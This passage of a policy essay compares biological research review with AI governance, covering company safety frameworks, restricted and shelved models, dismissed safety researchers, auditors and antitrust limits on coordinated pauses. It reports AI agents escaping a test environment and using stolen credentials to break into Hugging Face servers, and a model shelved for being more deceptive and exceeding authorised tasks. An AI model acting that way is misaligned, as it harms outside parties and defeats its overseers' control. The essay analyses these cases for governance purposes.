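The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and began making legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. According to The Decoder, the committee considered the findings important and so did not require the team to withhold the study. The researchers still decided not to publish it. The university told journalists that its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand,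 Live Science reported.

Pressure from the forum's moderators and Reddit stopped formal publication of the results, but a summary had already circulated. The moderators and Reddit learned of the experiment only after the researchers had collected their data. The ethics committee stopped neither the experiment nor its publication. The case shows that public complaint can stop publication of a study that formal review has approved, but may come too late to protect the people involved.

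### Who reviews models inside companies

AI companies test their most capable models and compare the results with thresholds they have set for themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, for example, a group of staff examines the evidence and recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

The framework has two main thresholds. A model with "high" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A model with "critical" capability could open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Most decisions the public hears about concern release.

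In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It was not sure that the model had crossed the company's threshold for requiring these safeguards. The review changed how the model was released, but is not publicly known to have delayed the release.

Checks at release come too late if a model does harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information for a task. A biologist would call this a failure of biosafety, and a rule about who may use the finished model would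 not have prevented it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, citing a large improvement in the model's ability to hack software. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. This resembles the arrangement Microsoft's researchers made with DNA companies.

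In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This gave Anthropic's concern some independent support, though outsiders could not easily tell whether the danger justified the restriction.

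On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's own restriction thus delayed general access to this level of capability by about two months. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Unlike the earlier restriction, this was a government decision that Anthropic could not overrule.

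OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

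This is among the clearest public cases of a company's safety review stopping the release of a finished model. The review barely delayed this line of research, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Epoch AI found that the model roughly matched Anthropic's strongest public model.

OpenAI's commercial interests may have aligned with its safety standards, because customers have little use for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted badly and that was dangerous mainly to other people. Claude Mythos Preview was closer to that, and Anthropic gave up some sales for at least two months by restricting it.

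Both companies reviewed their own models. A safety team may be separate from the people who trained a model, but both groups work for a company that wants to sell it. University boards have a similar conflict of interest with less money at stake, although a company's reviewers can test the model itself.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders can check a company's safety claims only if people inside it give them information. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave few details.

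The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

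Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside evaluator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed, and Chan reports neither.

The three dismissed employees wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about them had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly on safety. If so, employees may tell the next evaluator less, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

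### The auditors due by 31 December

The White House has since asked companies to bring in more outsiders. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

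The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

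*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. That could change if the White House makes the framework binding, which it is considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, an auditor who objects to a model will have only the power the company agrees to give. The companies also choose and presumably pay their auditors, who may not want to lose a client by being too strict.

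Auditors could still be useful without a veto. They may learn about problems before release, whereas the Zurich moderators and most conference reviewers saw the work only when it was finished. Their usefulness will depend partly on whether the companies let them examine models during training and publish their findings.

### Projects abandoned before anyone built a system

There seems to be no well-documented public case of scientific review ending an AI research project over its hazards before the researchers had built anything. GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra had all finished training when their developers restricted or shelved them.

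Hazard review may have stopped some AI research, since the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed knew of systems that organisations had abandoned early. A company that cancels a training run because of its risks has little reason to announce it, since doing so would tell competitors what it had been attempting.

Stanford University has reviewed AI projects early enough to stop them. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel that reviews proposals to one of the university's AI funds. Applicants must identify their project's risks to society and explain how they will reduce them, and they cannot receive the money until they complete the process.

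The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who later answered questions about the review, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. People who had just received a grant may have been polite about the process, but the figure suggests that review before funding can redirect a substantial share of AI projects. Changes are easy at that stage because the researchers have not yet trained a model or collected data.

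## Whether the biological record applies to AI research

AI companies usually judge how hazardous a model is after they have trained it, whereas the firmest refusals in biology came before the experiment. People who want AI to learn from biology generally reason as follows:

1. Review has sometimes stopped, delayed or redirected hazardous biological research.
2. It did so through particular levers, such as control of grants or of dangerous microbes.
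3. AI research has the same levers or good substitutes.
4. So review could also restrain hazardous AI research.

The first two premises are fairly secure, at least for a small number of projects, but the third is doubtful. Pessimists depend on a similar premise when they argue that AI review will fail because biological review stopped so little research. If the two fields have different ways of controlling research, the biological record is weak evidence for either side.

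RAND compared the governance of several earlier technologies and concluded that the right model for AI depends on how AI develops. An international structure like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that can be monitored and controlled.

### Five levers

| Lever in biology | Nearest equivalent in AI | Main weakness of the equivalent |
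|---|---|---|
| A dominant public funder | Company boards and investors | They want the product |
| Dangerous microbes and secure laboratories | Large computing clusters | Copying a finished model is cheap |
| A small community | A few leading companies | They compete with each other and with companies abroad |
| Agreement on the hazard | Warnings from company leaders and staff | No agreed line between safe and dangerous training |
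| Review before the experiment | The decision to start training | Many hazards appear only after training |

The largest gap is that biology's review system depends on government funding. NIH could keep enhanced-pathogen work out of two of the four projects it sent for P3CO review because the researchers wanted its money. Privately funded biology was not subject to that control, though officials believed there was little of it. The leading AI companies pay for their own training runs, so the same system would miss most of the AI work that matters.

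Computing clusters look more promising, because a government can find a large building full of specialised chips and restrict who buys the chips. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed export controls on chips among the measures safety advocates had pursued, but he thought these measures were not enough.

Clusters are also harder to police than microbes. Smallpox virus is always dangerous, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, so an inspector would have to know what the company was doing with them. Controlling clusters also does little once somebody has downloaded the weights, because people can copy the file without the laboratory and skill needed to grow microbes.

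An agreement among the leading AI companies would need very few signatures, but so did Szilard's 1939 plan, and three physicists in Paris were enough to end it. Cheating would also be harder to detect in AI than in molecular biology, where scientists had to publish to get credit. Quartz points out that secrecy comes naturally to the few powerful companies behind generative AI, and a company can profit from a new training method without describing it.

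Foreign competitors make agreement harder still. Fortune (2026) reports a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. It also reports that some experts therefore suggest a deal like nuclear arms control, with each side able to check on the other.

Alarm has grown quickly inside AI companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Leo Gao compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown. But people can agree that AI is moving too fast without agreeing on what to stop. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA named two types of experiment, so a biologist could tell whether a plan fell under either. A limit on a model's capability is harder to apply, because researchers have no comparable way to tell in advance whether a model will exceed it.

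Review before training is difficult because a general-purpose model improves at many tasks at once, including some its developer was not thinking about. Biology has surprises too, as the mousepox study showed, but Ron Fouchier set out to learn whether bird flu could spread between mammals, and a reviewer could have judged that aim in advance. Early review should work better for AI training that deliberately targets a hazardous capability.

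On the whole, AI research resembles biology more in the conditions that helped biologists agree to voluntary pauses than in the powers that let officials refuse experiments. The select agent program could deny requests because the law gave it control over particular microbes and toxins, regardless of who funded the research. AI developers do not need approval from a comparable office for a training run.

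### Asilomar as a model

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* observes that people keep asking whether new technologies, including AI, mark "another Asilomar moment". In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, developed a set of AI principles at a meeting at Asilomar.

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* supports comparing AI with recombinant DNA, and its main lesson from 1975 is that oversight and innovation can coexist. The history of recombinant DNA supports this, since the industry grew while the rules were in force. But the rules also became looser as evidence of safety accumulated, and the evidence about AI might be less reassuring.

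Michael Rogers, who covered the 1975 conference for Rolling Stone, makes a more modest case for caution. He thinks it is presumptuous to expect to reverse-engineer either the genome or consciousness in a few decades, but he considers it a good thing if researchers overestimate their progress and are too careful as a result (Rogers, 2023).

The critics are mostly concerned with who gets to decide. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute's process copied problematic features of the original, including an invitation-only meeting of experts. They conclude that it restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that scientific self-regulation can win public acquiescence in the short run but has ultimately led to distrust. Paul Berg, by contrast, thought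 the scientists' openness had earned them trust.

A more practical difficulty is that the 1975 Asilomar conference may have succeeded only because its organisers deliberately kept to questions of safety. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), this was the consensus when one of the few non-scientists at the conference brought back many of its leaders 25 years later, along with historians, ethicists and others, to ask whether the same outcome would still be possible.

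The 1975 Asilomar conference would be hard to repeat with AI companies. Its participants could discuss how to contain a bacterium without settling who should profit from it, but a proposal to slow AI development directly affects which company leads the market and which country leads the field. Even if the companies left those subjects off the agenda, the participants would still have them in mind.

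In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy gathered 300 people from six continents at Asilomar for the four-day anniversary meeting, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The topics included AI as well as pathogen research and biological weapons, the organisers say in the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

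The participants wrote "entreaties" (recommendations and calls for dialogue), some of them on the combination of AI and synthetic biology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that each needed endorsements from at least 10% of attendees, or about 30 people. This allowed a wide range of views, but an entreaty could pass even if most attendees disliked it, whereas an overwhelming majority supported the 1975 statement.

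### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

In computer security, researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker first and publish the flaw later. Some AI researchers cited this practice to argue against withholding models. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University graduates who copied GPT-2, pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months.

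*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that this reasoning may not carry over to AI. It compares what a publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. Attackers gain most if they could not have discovered the result themselves but are skilled enough to use it. Defenders gain only if a good defence exists and they can put it in place at a reasonable cost.

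Software does well on the second test. Developers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, and the patch removes the flaw completely. But many misuses of AI exploit social habits rather than software flaws. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a patch can't change.

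Software that detects AI-generated material may help less than it seems to. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to improve detection. When the team removed the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They left out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

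This argument makes AI look more like biology, where a vaccine may take years or never arrive. But it applies to some 2026 models more than others. With a model like Claude Mythos Preview, a head start of a few months is useful because defenders can repair software flaws in that time. It would be much less useful with a model good at impersonating people or designing pathogens.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This would not have helped the French physicists of 1939, who worried that the rest of the field would decide differently. The rule suits a conference or journal better, since either can apply one policy to many authors.

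AI does have one advantage at publication, because nobody can work out a large model's weights from a paper. Redacting the bird flu papers, by contrast, looked futile partly because a knowledgeable virologist could work out the missing methods. A rival without the weights has to train its own model, so withholding them keeps the capability from people who can't afford to do that, even when the paper describes the method in full.

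### Agreements to slow down and competition law

The scientists who signed the 1974 letter asked colleagues to postpone experiments. If AI companies made a similar agreement, competitors would be agreeing to hold back products, which may be illegal. Hua and Belfield described this tension between cooperation and competition law in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), before any leading company had proposed a slowdown.

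Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in that category.

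His example is a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each company decides independently whether to pause, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with an outside auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to work, but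 they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Good intentions may not help even under the rule of reason. An engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to a defence based on catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

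On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for.

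The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

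Four public statements on one day seem like weak evidence of a binding agreement. But the plaintiffs' distinction leaves the companies with the option of pausing alone, which Anthropic considers nearly useless. It argues that another company would take the lead and nothing else would change.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, speaking personally, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted to protect their position from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse"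 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

A pause could preserve the leading AI companies' advantage and save them money, so it is reasonable to be suspicious when they warn of danger. But a company can benefit from restrictions and still be right about the hazard, as biologists could when they wrote rules for their own laboratories.

Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter telling a company whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert favoured regulating AI in advance instead, and another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that limit competition. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators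 had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, but no such exemption appears to have become law.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Recombinant DNA research similarly moved from a voluntary pause in July 1974 to the NIH Guidelines in June 1976. That required no new law because NIH could attach the rules to its grants. Similar rules for AI would probably require an act of Congress, which Felstead does not expect soon.

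Competition law is unlikely to be the only obstacle to a pause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three rivals were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. They evidently can cooperate when it protects their business, but a pause would cost them revenue, and each would have to trust the others to keep to it.

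### One training run through four reviews

Suppose a company wants to train a model to exploit software flaws better than any existing model, and plans to sell it to organisations that defend computer networks. Because the hazardous capability is the purpose of the training, reviewers can discuss it before the company builds the model.

**Before funding.** The company's leaders decide whether to pay for the computing time. If they refuse, the company has no model that thieves could steal or its staff could lose control of. Reviewers could also redirect the project, perhaps towards training a model to find and repair flaws but not exploit them, although the skills overlap. They would have to rely on a forecast, and a rival could still go ahead. An outside board could compare proposals from several companies, but Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the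 technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

Before training starts, a refusal can still prevent the model from existing, but it costs more than an earlier refusal because the company has already hired staff and reserved hardware. Reviewers can ask for a trial on a small model, better protection for the weights, and capability levels at which training must stop. They can also insist on a more secure test environment, which might prevent an escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Axios reports that OpenAI paused training after that breach, and Fortune reported a second pause in September after another escape. A company can therefore stop training partway through, but in both cases OpenAI did so only after its agents had escaped.

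**Before release**, the model exists, so reviewers can measure what it does. They can withhold it or give it only to defenders, which prevents most outsiders from misusing it. But they are too late to prevent an accident during training, and thieves could still steal the weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wants the government to have power at this stage too, with releases "blocked or reversed" if models do not meet high safety standards. Reversal is practical while the model runs only on the company's computers, but people who have downloaded the weights will keep their copies.

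Suppose the company has restricted the model and now wants to publish a paper on how it was trained. Reviewers can ask the company to leave out the training method and code, which would slow down other laboratories that could afford a similar run, but they can do nothing about the company's own model. Competitors would learn from even a heavily redacted paper that the approach works, and that may be enough to make them try it.
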